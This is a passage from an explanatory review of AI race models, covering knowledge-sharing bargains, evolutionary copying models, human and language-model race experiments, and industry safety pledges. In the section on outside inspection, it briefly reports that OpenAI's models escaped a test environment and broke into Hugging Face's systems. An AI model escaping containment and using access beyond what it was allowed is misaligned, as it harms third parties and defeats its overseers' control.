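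Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the laggard resumes research or the leader stops sharing, both return to racing permanently. Nobody outside the agreement has to enforce it.

The leader is guaranteed to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets a steady supply of tested knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting. However, the laggard must accept that it will lose the main prize, and the leader keeps the final discovery to itself.

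The bargain holds only if neither side prefers to race, which depends on the gap between them. A laggard just behind the leader has a good chance of overtaking it and won't want to stop. If the laggard is far behind, the leader has little reason to share. In one numerical example, the bargain holds when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. The laggard would break it at a gap of one, and the leader would break it at three or more.

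Raising the stakes can make a bargain possible. In that example, losing the race to transformative AI reduces a state's payoff by 4 per period, while research reduces it by 1. If losing reduced it by only 1, the laggard would accept the bargain at any gap, but the leader would never offer it, because it would not fear losing enough to give up the everyday benefits of keeping its discoveries to itself.

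The outcome depends heavily on the size of these everyday benefits. If they are small, a laggard that is far enough behind will stop even without a bargain. If they are larger, it keeps researching however far behind it is, and an agreement may be possible only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. If they are larger still, no agreement works. Agreement is more likely if accidents would be very harmful, because a leader may share with even a distant laggard to stop it causing them.

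### Why not simply pay the laggard?

Under a cash deal, the laggard learns nothing while the leader moves further ahead. Once the laggard was too far behind to compete, the leader could stop paying. Foreseeing this, the laggard would restart its research just before that point, so the leader would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, so the deal may never begin. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because it keeps the laggard strong enough to resume racing. Stafford and Trager find that this advantage matters most when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably far off, and that under other conditions cash works when sharing doesn't.

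Stafford and Trager also test the bargain when one side can't see what the other is doing. If the laggard can research secretly, an agreement can still hold when transformative AI is distant or accidents are likely or damaging, since an accident would expose the cheating. If the leader can hide its discoveries, it can promise to share one at a time on a fixed schedule. But an unlucky leader may run out of discoveries to share, and the laggard, unable to tell bad luck from cheating, would go back to racing. They don't test a case where neither side can see what the other is doing.

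In practice, it is also hard to decide how much knowledge counts as one discovery. One proposed solution is for the leader to hand over all its research up to a certain date.

### The nuclear precedent

Stafford and Trager use the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their real-world case. In the early 1960s President Kennedy warned of a large increase in nuclear-armed states within a decade. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. The first US–Soviet proposals for the treaty focused on stopping the spread of weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots, and the final treaty also promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology.

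The history fits the bargain fairly well, since several of the objecting countries were close enough to a bomb to worry the superpowers but not close enough to prefer finishing one. However, Stafford and Trager acknowledge that alliances with nuclear powers also discouraged countries from building their own weapons. They cite the historian Dane Swango, who denies that the United States committed to such a trade when it ratified the treaty, and studies that found countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons. One of those studies also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

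The AI version would require more of the laggard in one respect, because a state that agreed to let its rival reach AGI first would have to accept a loss of unknown size. Nuclear weapons already existed when countries signed the treaty, and the superpowers could not keep the laggards from knowing what they were giving up. Stafford and Trager also count only the racers' interests, and note that a complete ban on the most dangerous technologies might be better for everyone else.

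### What each result depends on

| Change | When it helps | When it harms | Model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities become public instead of private | Decisiveness is low or moderate | Decisiveness is high | Emery-Xu and colleagues |
| The laggard catches up | Enmity is high and the laggard's weaker technology has a fair chance of ending the race | Enmity is moderate, or the weaker technology is poor | Stafford and colleagues |
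| The most powerful version becomes safer | States already use it at every stage | States were holding it back | Stafford and colleagues |
| The gap widens before a knowledge-sharing bargain | The laggard was too close to accept | The leader no longer feels threatened (if everyday benefits are large) | Stafford and Trager |
| The stakes of reaching transformative AI rise | The leader was too secure to share | The laggard is close enough to try to win | Stafford and Trager |
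| Enmity rises | Never | Total risk rises or stays the same | Stafford and colleagues |

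## When does a race call for regulation, and do people behave as the models say?

In the models described so far, developers calculate their best choices. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, assume instead that developers copy whoever is doing well. They ask when this copying leads to reckless development, and therefore when regulation would help. They also advise that governments should sometimes encourage risk-taking.

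### How the copying model works

Two developers race to dominate a field of AI, which takes W steps. A safe developer takes one step per round and pays a cost c for its precautions. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves s times as fast, so it finishes in W/s rounds. In each round the two share revenue b from the products they have built so far. Whoever finishes first wins a prize B, and developers who finish together split it.

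A developer that is always unsafe has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. It may also be caught cutting corners, in which case it loses that round's revenue but can still win the prize.

Han and colleagues model a population of 100 developers who race one another in pairs. Each developer follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying the rival's last move. From time to time, a developer compares its average earnings with another's, and the more the other earns by comparison, the more likely the first is to adopt the other's strategy. Occasionally, a developer tries a strategy at random. The researchers calculate how often each strategy prevails in the long run.

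In this approach, called evolutionary game theory, developers can copy successful strategies without understanding the game, but only if they can see the results of many races. A race to AGI would have few competitors and might happen only once, so the model is probably a better guide to how habits spread through an industry than to what a laboratory would do near the end of the race.

### The two thresholds in a short race

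In a short race the prize is worth far more than the revenue along the way, so b and c hardly matter. Han and colleagues measure earnings per round. Two safe developers each get B/2 after W rounds. Two unsafe developers each expect (1 − p)B/2, but they get it s times as quickly, so they earn s(1 − p) times as much per round. Safety is better for the developers as a group if s(1 − p) is less than 1, which gives

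p > 1 − 1/s

Safety may still fail to spread, because a safe developer gets no prize when it meets an unsafe one. Suppose a developer is equally likely to meet either kind. A safe developer earns B/2 against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Adjusted for its speed, an unsafe developer earns s(1 − p)B against a safe rival and half that against an unsafe one. The safe strategy earns more on average if 1/2 is greater than 1.5 × s(1 − p), which gives

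p > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s = 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. The table shows what one developer earns at four levels of risk if the prize is 100, adjusted for how quickly it finishes.

| Risk of a setback (p) | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Strategy that spreads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 50 | 60 | 120 | 0 | Unsafe |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 0 | Unsafe |
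| 0.7 | 50 | 22.5 | 45 | 0 | Unsafe |
| 0.9 | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | 0 | Safe |

Han and colleagues call the range below 0.33 the innovation zone. Unsafe development spreads there, but it earns developers the most, so forcing them to be safe would reduce their earnings. The range above 0.78 is the compliance zone, where safe development spreads without regulation. Regulation is useful only in the dilemma zone between the two thresholds, where developers would all earn more if they were all safe, but unsafe development spreads anyway.

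The dilemma zone contains two different games. At p = 0.6 the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Above p = 0.67 they form a stag hunt, so credible assurances might be enough without penalties. The game is still a stag hunt in the compliance zone, where if both developers are unsafe, either would lose by becoming safe alone. A large population escapes this trap through random experiments, but a handful of laboratories might not, so regulation could be useful in the compliance zone too.

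Conditional safety doesn't change the thresholds in a short race, because a developer has already lost the lead by the time it reacts to an unsafe rival. Ordinary monitoring doesn't help either, because an unsafe developer will give up some revenue to win the prize. Adding competitors makes the problem worse. With five developers, the upper threshold rises from 0.78 to 0.94, since one unsafe developer can take the prize from all the others.

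The innovation zone depends on counting earnings per round rather than in total. Two unsafe developers win the same prize as two safe ones, but they win it sooner and risk losing it. If total earnings are counted instead, they are worse off at any p above zero, and the thresholds become 0 and 0.67 for any s. Counting per round assumes that finishing 50% faster is worth 50% more. That is a strong assumption for a race that happens once, although getting the prize early is certainly worth something to a firm that can go on to another race.

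### Why the advice changes for long races

In a long race the prize is too distant to matter much, so developers care mainly about revenue in each round. In the main example b is 4 and c is 1, so two safe developers earn 1 each per round. If nobody is checking, two unsafe developers earn 2(1 − p) each, which is more when p is below 0.5. Conditionally safe developers tend to displace unsafe ones once p is above 0.25. When p is between 0.25 and 0.5, developers can therefore end up being safe even though they would earn more if they both took risks.

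Monitoring can have a similar effect at lower levels of risk. When an unsafe developer is caught, its safe rival gets the whole market for that round, so safe behaviour spreads even if the danger is small. Han and colleagues conclude that in these conditions governments should promote risk-taking, for example by monitoring less.

The benefit they describe as speedier innovation does not come from speed. Total revenue per round is b however fast the developers work, so two unsafe developers gain only the money they save on precautions.

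The 0.25 threshold also depends on an odd feature of the payoffs. Against an unsafe rival, a conditionally safe developer behaves unsafely from the second round onwards, but the equations include no risk of a setback for it. If it ran the same risk as its rival, its threshold would rise to 0.5, which would remove this argument for encouraging risk but not the one based on monitoring.

### When a setback hurts other people

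Han and colleagues measure social welfare as the developers' average payoff, and in their main model a setback hurts only the developer that caused it. In their supplement, they test a version in which a safe developer also loses some or all of its earnings when its unsafe rival has a setback. They report that the main results still hold.

That test is weaker than it seems. In a short race, the safe developer has already lost the prize, so it has little left to lose. The risk threshold above which safety is better for the group can't change, because it compares two safe developers with two unsafe ones, and the supplement leaves both payoffs unchanged. If a setback to either unsafe developer ruined both, and the setbacks were independent, each would keep its earnings with probability (1 − p)². With s = 1.5, the threshold would fall from 0.33 to 0.18.

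In long races, unsafe development spreads more when rivals share the damage it causes, because the damage also hurts careful developers. Han and colleagues count this spread as an improvement in welfare when the risk is low, and as a reason for less regulation.

The model includes no harm to people outside the race, even in the supplement. Suppose each setback harms the public k times as much as it harms the developer. In the short race, the risk above which safety is better for everyone becomes (1 − 1/s)/(1 + k). With s = 1.5, this threshold is 0.17 if the public is harmed as much as the developer and 0.03 if it is harmed nine times as much. The upper threshold stays at 0.78 because developers ignore the harm to others. In the second case, regulation would help at almost any risk between 0.03 and 0.78.

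The public might also gain from getting the technology sooner, which would push the lower threshold back up. Even so, the advice to encourage risk-taking fits products whose failure mainly hurts the companies that make them, not a technology that could cause a disaster for everyone, which is the danger in most models of an AGI race.

### Networks, sanctions and pledges

In the original model, any developer may race any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places developers on networks where each competes only with its neighbours. The results barely change on a regular grid. Unsafe development becomes less common in almost all conditions, in both short and long races, on networks where a few developers have many connections and most have few. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole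 industry by focusing on a minority of participants. But their simulations use 100 to about 1,000 developers, and there are too few leading AI developers to form such a network by themselves.

Han and several of the same co-authors also studied penalties and rewards in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2021). Punishing unsafe developers can slow them down, but it can also suppress innovation that would have been worth the risk. Rewarding safe developers so they can work faster avoids this problem in several scenarios.

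*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), by the same group, models a race in which developers choose whether to sign a binding promise to be safe. Only those that sign and then break the promise face sanctions. In short races this scheme produces good outcomes across the scenarios the group considers, and a regulator doesn't need to know which zone the race is in. But someone must be able to detect and punish broken promises.

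### Taxes and public procurement

Naudé and Dimitri (2020), in *The race for an artificial general intelligence*, model the race as an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research but only the winner gets the prize. Weak teams stay out because they have little chance of recovering their costs. Naudé and Dimitri therefore expect the number of serious competitors to remain small, which would make public control easier.

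They also consider an intermediate prize, a valuable product that falls short of AGI. They think such a prize makes public control more urgent, because it gives teams more reason to invest and raises the chance that somebody reaches AGI. The later commercial success of chatbots has made this part of the model look more relevant.

They propose taxing AI and using public procurement, in which governments would buy AI systems and set conditions for the suppliers. A tax makes winning less valuable. Procurement can raise the standard that teams must meet to compete and reward them for working together. Both policies suit a race between firms in one country better than a race between countries.

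### How people played the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to play a version of the copying model's game. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, an online platform. Many timed out or failed a comprehension test, and the main analysis covers 338.

Each participant ran a company racing one competitor. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They earned 1 unit each if both were safe and 2 each if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

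Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the game. The probability of a setback was the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by the treatment's maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players could see both companies' choices, progress and accumulated risk.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices (from round 2) | Expected earnings if both are always safe | Expected earnings if both are always unsafe |
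| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 59 | 7 |

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance. They expected players to make fewer unsafe choices at 90% than at 60%, and players' attitudes to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict how they played. The data supported neither prediction. At 90%, players chose unsafe development more than half the time, although two players who always did so could expect to earn about an eighth as much as two who always chose safe development.

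The researchers added the 10% treatment later, after seeing that people weren't playing as the model predicted. People made unsafe choices more often in it than in the other two treatments, and the difference is statistically significant in a direct comparison. But the treatments ran on different dates with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics.

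The copying model predicted people's choices badly at high risk. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) reconstructed it in *Humans Are More Diverse* and report that, with its main settings, it predicts unsafe choices 99% of the time at 10% risk, 98% at 60% and only 2% at 90%. The sudden drop occurs partly because a loser faces no setback in this game, so at 90% risk a player can do better by staying just behind an unsafe rival. People's choices didn't show this drop. Fernández Domingos and Han match the data more closely by making success count for less in copying and by adding more random changes of strategy. They chose these settings to fit the results, so the better match isn't an independent test.

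### Did falling behind make players reckless?

The paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han ran after their registered predictions had failed, but the clearest pattern in that analysis is imitation. In a simple regression, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had made one in the previous round. In the type of regression they had registered in advance, which allows for differences between pairs of players, the association is weaker and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057).

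The evidence about falling behind is less solid. In the simple regression, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose unsafe development, though this result is not significant either. The expected effect appears in a regression that lets the effect of race position depend on both players' choices in the previous round. If both had just been safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but this is significant only if the regression also includes the player's first choice (p = 0.048). If the player had just been unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose unsafe development again.

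A player's position is also hard to separate from temperament, because players usually fall behind by being careful. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these associations don't show that one round's events caused the next round's choices. Their result is only weak evidence that laggards gamble, as they do in the models of races between states.

### Language models in the same game

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player game and compared their first five rounds with those of 340 human players. The share of unsafe choices varied enormously:

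| Player | Unsafe choices, rounds 1–5 |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models.

GPT-5.4-nano's average came closest to the human average, but it played differently. About half of its games matched none of the eleven common patterns that a clustering program found in the combined data. The human games included all eleven patterns, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into just three.

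The language models also reacted differently to risk. Claude Opus 5 was almost always unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, much as the copying model predicts for those two cases. GPT-5-nano hardly responded to the risk.

The models' instructions affected their choices more than the rules of the game did. When Pham and colleagues told a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, the share of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The humans' measured attitudes to risk made almost no difference to their choices.

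It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules 97% of the time, but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17% of the time. They call their findings exploratory and don't treat the choices as a measure of how safe a model is. The results are also a good reason not to substitute language models for people in race experiments.

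### From a £2 prize to a laboratory

The human experiment is evidence against the idea that a large enough personal risk will make competitors careful. The players saw the exact risk on the screen and still took it. Developers of advanced AI have only rough and disputed estimates of the danger, so they could find it even easier to discount.

The experiment can't show that competition made people reckless, because every player had a competitor. Some players may have chosen unsafe development because it paid more in every round, or because losing £2 didn't worry them. A comparison group working alone would help separate these explanations.

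The 56% figure also can't be applied to laboratories or governments. The players were anonymous individuals in a game of about nine rounds, they couldn't negotiate, and their setbacks harmed nobody else. A laboratory could be more careful than they were, because staff may object, customers may leave and regulators may intervene, or less careful, because investors may demand quick results. The game also doesn't capture a government's fear of a rival's victory, since a losing player only misses a prize.

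The experiment didn't test regulation either. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding monitoring, liability, binding commitments or a coordinated slowdown to the game to see whether any of them stops players from responding to one unsafe choice with another.

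## What would make competing laboratories cooperate on safety?

In many of the models so far, all developers would prefer more caution, but none can achieve it by acting alone. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) asked what would make caution each company's best choice. All three listed OpenAI as their affiliation, so they were writing about their own employer's situation. They used a simple two-player game to identify the conditions that favour cooperation, then looked for policies that would create them.

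### Why ordinary incentives may fall short

Companies in most industries have reasons to make safe products even without an agreement with their competitors. Customers avoid products they know to be dangerous, courts make companies pay for harm, and regulators can fine them. Askell and colleagues think the same pressures act on AI companies, but more weakly.

Customers can refuse to buy dangerous products only if they can recognise them, and even developers can't fully explain what a neural network does. Waiting for systems to fail is a poor way to identify the dangerous ones if a single failure could be catastrophic. Developers may also overestimate the safety of their own systems, and regulators who can't measure the danger may make the rules too strict or too lax.

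Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product, just as a car with faulty brakes endangers pedestrians. A court can make a company pay only for harm it can trace to that company. It also can't collect more than the company has, so if a $10 billion accident would bankrupt the company, a $100 billion accident would cost it no more.

In 2019, when few rules had been written for AI, Askell and colleagues warned that companies could move to countries with looser ones. There are more rules now. Under California's SB 53, for example, OpenAI faces penalties if it breaks its own safety framework. But such penalties can also give a company a reason to make fewer safety commitments. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says the company wrote a narrower framework to comply with the law and left out some of its earlier commitments.

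Competition weakens these incentives further, because time spent on safety may let a rival get ahead. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues argue that the most plausible explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and customers have made safety failures expensive for the companies themselves.

This argument assumes that being first is valuable. A company that enters later can build on the leader's research, see what customers want and learn what regulators will allow. Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that these benefits often outweigh those of going first, and they accept that the first-mover advantage in AI may be weak or absent. They present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios rather than a prediction.

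### How much trust is enough?

Suppose two companies each choose to be careful or hasty. Each gets 4 if both are careful and 1 if both are hasty. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and its hasty rival gets 3. If a company thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, its expected payoff is 4p from being careful and 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1 from being hasty. Being careful is therefore better if p is above 50%.

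Now suppose that a hasty laboratory gets a payoff of 5 against a careful rival. The expected payoff from haste becomes 4p + 1, which is more than the 4p from care for every p. The game has changed from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma, so haste is the better choice however much a laboratory trusts its rival to be careful.

Askell and colleagues list five factors that favour cooperation. One is trust, and the other four each correspond to one of the payoffs. The table starts from the first version of the game and improves each payoff by half a unit.

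| Factor | What it means | Change in the example | Trust needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High trust | The rival seems likely to be careful | p rises | 50% |
| Shared upside | Both gain a lot if both are careful | 4 becomes 4.5 | 40% |
| Low exposure | A careful company loses little to a hasty rival | 0 becomes 0.5 | 33% |
| Low advantage | A hasty company gains little from a careful rival | 3 becomes 2.5 | 40% |
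| Shared downside | Both do badly if both are hasty | 1 becomes 0.5 | 33% |

The factors reinforce each other. If a company needs less trust in its rival to be careful, the rival has more reason to expect it to be careful. Distrust can spread in the same way.

Making mutual haste worse doesn't solve the problem by itself when haste against a careful rival yields 5. If mutual haste yields −1, for example, the companies are in a game of chicken, and care is better only when p is below 50%. More trust then makes haste more attractive. Askell and colleagues mention this exception in their footnotes. Convincing laboratories that a reckless race would be disastrous may therefore lead each to hope that the other will hold back.

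A penalty for rushing is more dependable. In all three versions of the game, an expected penalty of more than 1 makes being careful the better choice whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half the violations, the penalty itself has to be more than 2.

A race with no end point still gives companies a reason to hurry, but also repeated chances to reward care and punish haste. In the version where haste gets a company 5, suppose that one hasty move makes the rival hasty for good. The company that hurried first then gets 5 once and 1 in each later round, instead of 4 in every round. Care is better if the chance of another round is always above 25%. A sudden leap in capability could remove those later rounds, and Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress would make the race more like a game played only once.

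### Changing what companies believe

Askell and colleagues recommend four strategies: correcting false beliefs, collaborating on research, opening development to outside scrutiny, and rewarding high safety standards. The rewards could be praise, money or early access to new computing hardware, and the law could penalise companies that fall short.

Correcting companies' mistaken beliefs can help them cooperate even if the payoffs stay the same. If the true payoff for haste is 3 but both companies believe it is 5, that mistake will lead them to race. Askell and colleagues think companies may also underestimate the danger, care too much about their rank, or see their interests as more opposed than they are. Public statements can show companies that others share their concerns. The 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, for example, committed their signatories to avoiding an arms race.

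Hostile talk can discourage cooperation. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the particularly bitter relationship between OpenAI and Anthropic for something like a race to build more powerful models. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might have come more slowly without this rivalry.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

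In its Charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

OpenAI's promise to stop racing a safety-conscious project that is ahead, and to help it instead, mainly reduces that project's exposure. The project could delay its work for safety tests without worrying that OpenAI would overtake it, though other competitors still might. The promise might also increase the shared upside, because only a safety-conscious project would qualify for OpenAI's help. If the leader were reckless, the promise wouldn't apply, and OpenAI could go on racing in the most dangerous case.

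Such a promise is believable only from a company that wouldn't lose much if somebody else won. The Charter says OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build beneficial AGI. This attitude corresponds to low enmity in the race models, though OpenAI's investors may feel differently. In Stafford and Trager's bargain between states, the laggard receives older discoveries in exchange for stopping its research, while the Charter asks for nothing in return.

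OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause, and the clause's current status is unclear. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) required the new for-profit company to publish the Charter as the principles it would use to carry out its mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a similar commitment. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) treats this as a renewal of the promise, but says the clause doesn't legally bind the company because it isn't in the certificate of incorporation.

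Six months later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published five principles that don't include the clause. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. That may be what the company intends, but it hadn't formally withdrawn the Charter, which was still on its website in August 2026. In a policy agenda published in June, OpenAI (2026) said the five newer principles guide its work.

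In September 2026 Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stood by the promise and to explain how it was preparing to keep it. Until OpenAI does, a competitor would be unwise to slow down in the belief that the promise will be kept. The collaboration Altman describes might be easier, since nobody would have to give up the race, but each company would need to trust the others to stop as well.

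### Joint safety research

If companies share safety solutions, each can be careful at lower cost. In the first version of the game, adding half a unit to both payoffs for care lowers the trust needed from 50% to 25%. Askell and colleagues connect joint research to all five factors, because it also shows companies what their competitors are working on and lets researchers get to know each other.

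Some companies were already collaborating in 2019, but Askell and colleagues found that few did so actively, particularly across borders. Companies didn't want to reveal product plans, and competition law restricts what rivals may do together. Security can also be an obstacle. OpenAI worried that its language model GPT-2 could be misused, so it released the model in stages and shared it with a small number of research partners. Altman now calls that worry misplaced, though he credits it with prompting OpenAI's practice of releasing systems gradually.

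Joint research could also backfire, as in Stafford and colleagues' model, if a partial improvement leads developers to use a technology they had been holding back.

### Outside inspection

Inspection can raise trust by showing that a company is keeping its word. A company that expects to be caught also has less to gain from cutting corners. If rivals can find out about it in time to respond, they risk less by cooperating. Askell and colleagues suggest that companies open up gradually, so that neither side risks much at any one stage.

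A company may also be careless without knowing it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Competitors who believed all of OpenAI's promises could therefore still have misjudged how careful it was.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry organisation, has inspected US nuclear power plants for decades and also spreads good practice. Askell and colleagues compare the institute with Responsible Care, a less successful programme in the chemical industry. They suggest that the nuclear scheme works better because a government regulator can monitor it and impose real penalties.

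AI companies already use some outside testing. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release, commits it to working with third parties on evaluations and stress tests of its safeguards. But according to Not For Private Gain, the newer framework written to satisfy regulators says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". Outside testing does less to reassure a company's rivals if the company can decline it.

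Inspectors also need an agreed standard to check against. Askell and colleagues warn that without one, companies may not be able to tell whether a rival has broken an agreement. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed its training after finding that a new model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. A company that slows down alone loses ground if its competitors carry on. In November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards, but also defended competition as a source of progress and a check on concentrated power.

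### Sharing the winnings

Askell and colleagues mention in a footnote that companies could agree to share the profits from winning. This would make haste less rewarding and leave a careful company with something if it lost. In the version of the game where a hasty company gets 5 and its careful rival gets 0, handing over 30% of the winner's gains changes the payoffs to 3.5 and 1.5. A company then does better by being careful whether its rival is careful (4 rather than 3.5) or hasty (1.5 rather than 1). Any share above 20% has this effect, provided that the winner's gains are money it can hand over. A government can't easily share military superiority, and after a disaster there may be nothing to share.

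If every winner instead gives 30% of the money to the public, the payoffs of 4, 5 and 1 all shrink by the same proportion, and haste still has a higher payoff. The promise that Bova and colleagues studied works like lower enmity in the 2013 model only if a losing team still values a safe outcome or gets some of the money.

OpenAI once had an arrangement of the public kind. It capped its investors' returns, with Microsoft's limit set at 100 times its initial investment, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*. Its nonprofit parent had the right to profits above the caps, which Obsolete, an AI newsletter, says might eventually have been worth trillions. The 2025 restructuring removed the caps.

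The nonprofit instead received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the shares' value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this right gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed over caution. The old caps would have sent money to the nonprofit rather than to OpenAI's competitors, so even they barely tested whether sharing profits between rivals makes a race safer.

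### Companies outside the agreement

An agreement between today's leading companies wouldn't bind a newcomer. Suppose that a company benefits from being careful only if all its rivals are careful too, and that it needs to be at least 50% sure they will be before it takes care itself. If the rivals choose independently, each of two must be at least 71% likely to be careful, and each of five at least 87%. A newcomer that has promised nothing may be much less likely to be careful, and it can catch up more easily if the leaders have slowed down.

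Published safety research would help even newcomers that refused inspections and kept their profits. A law could cover every company in a country, although some might move abroad. Early access to computing hardware might be a stronger incentive because newcomers need it as well. But if the leading companies decided among themselves who got early access, they might be protecting their own lead as much as safety.

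## What have industry coordination bodies done about racing?

AI companies have been forming joint bodies and signing shared safety pledges since 2016. Judging by the race models, a pledge helps most if rivals can see whether a company is keeping it and the company stands to lose a lot by breaking it. Few of these pledges meet either condition, and most don't limit the speed of development.

### From the Partnership on AI to Seoul

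Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016, and universities and campaign groups joined later. Members promised to support research, openness and public discussion of AI's effects. They accepted no limits on what they built or how quickly they built it, and nobody inspected them. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in October 2020 because it didn't think the Partnership had changed the companies' attitudes.

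Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI in October 2018 but didn't renew in 2020. Press reports attributed this to the cost of membership, though relations between the United States and China were also getting worse. Baidu's exit left the Partnership with no major Chinese developer.

The Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a January 2017 conference in California, address racing directly. The fifth of the 23 principles is that "teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". This covers safety precautions but not the speed of development. People signed as individuals, so the principle bound no company. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, the leaders of AI laboratories and some researchers who doubt that AI threatens human survival agreed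 to the principles.

Company leaders have been less willing to endorse restrictions. By the same account, they all supported a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which proposed no restrictions. Only Elon Musk backed that year's call for a six-month pause, and by October 2025 none had signed a statement calling for restrictions on developing superintelligence.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum admits only developers of the most advanced models, so its members are the companies racing each other. It publishes advice on good practice and helps fund safety research. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats, and dangerous capabilities. Sharing this information can make every member safer and requires little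 of them, but a member doesn't have to delay a model because of what it learns.

Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Four more joined later, two of them Chinese (MiniMax and 01.AI). Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy the model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below them.

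Each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. The companies also promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, but those that didn't faced no penalty. In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks, none of them Chinese.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

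Anthropic had made a similar promise on its own in September 2023, when its Responsible Scaling Policy said it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

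This resembles the 2013 model with public capabilities, in which the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. Anthropic's new position is defensible, because pausing alone in a close race might let a less careful developer win. But it makes the company least likely to pause when the race is close. The change also shows that rivals can place little trust in a promise that a company can withdraw whenever it likes.

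### The employees' letter

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace at which AI automates its own development.

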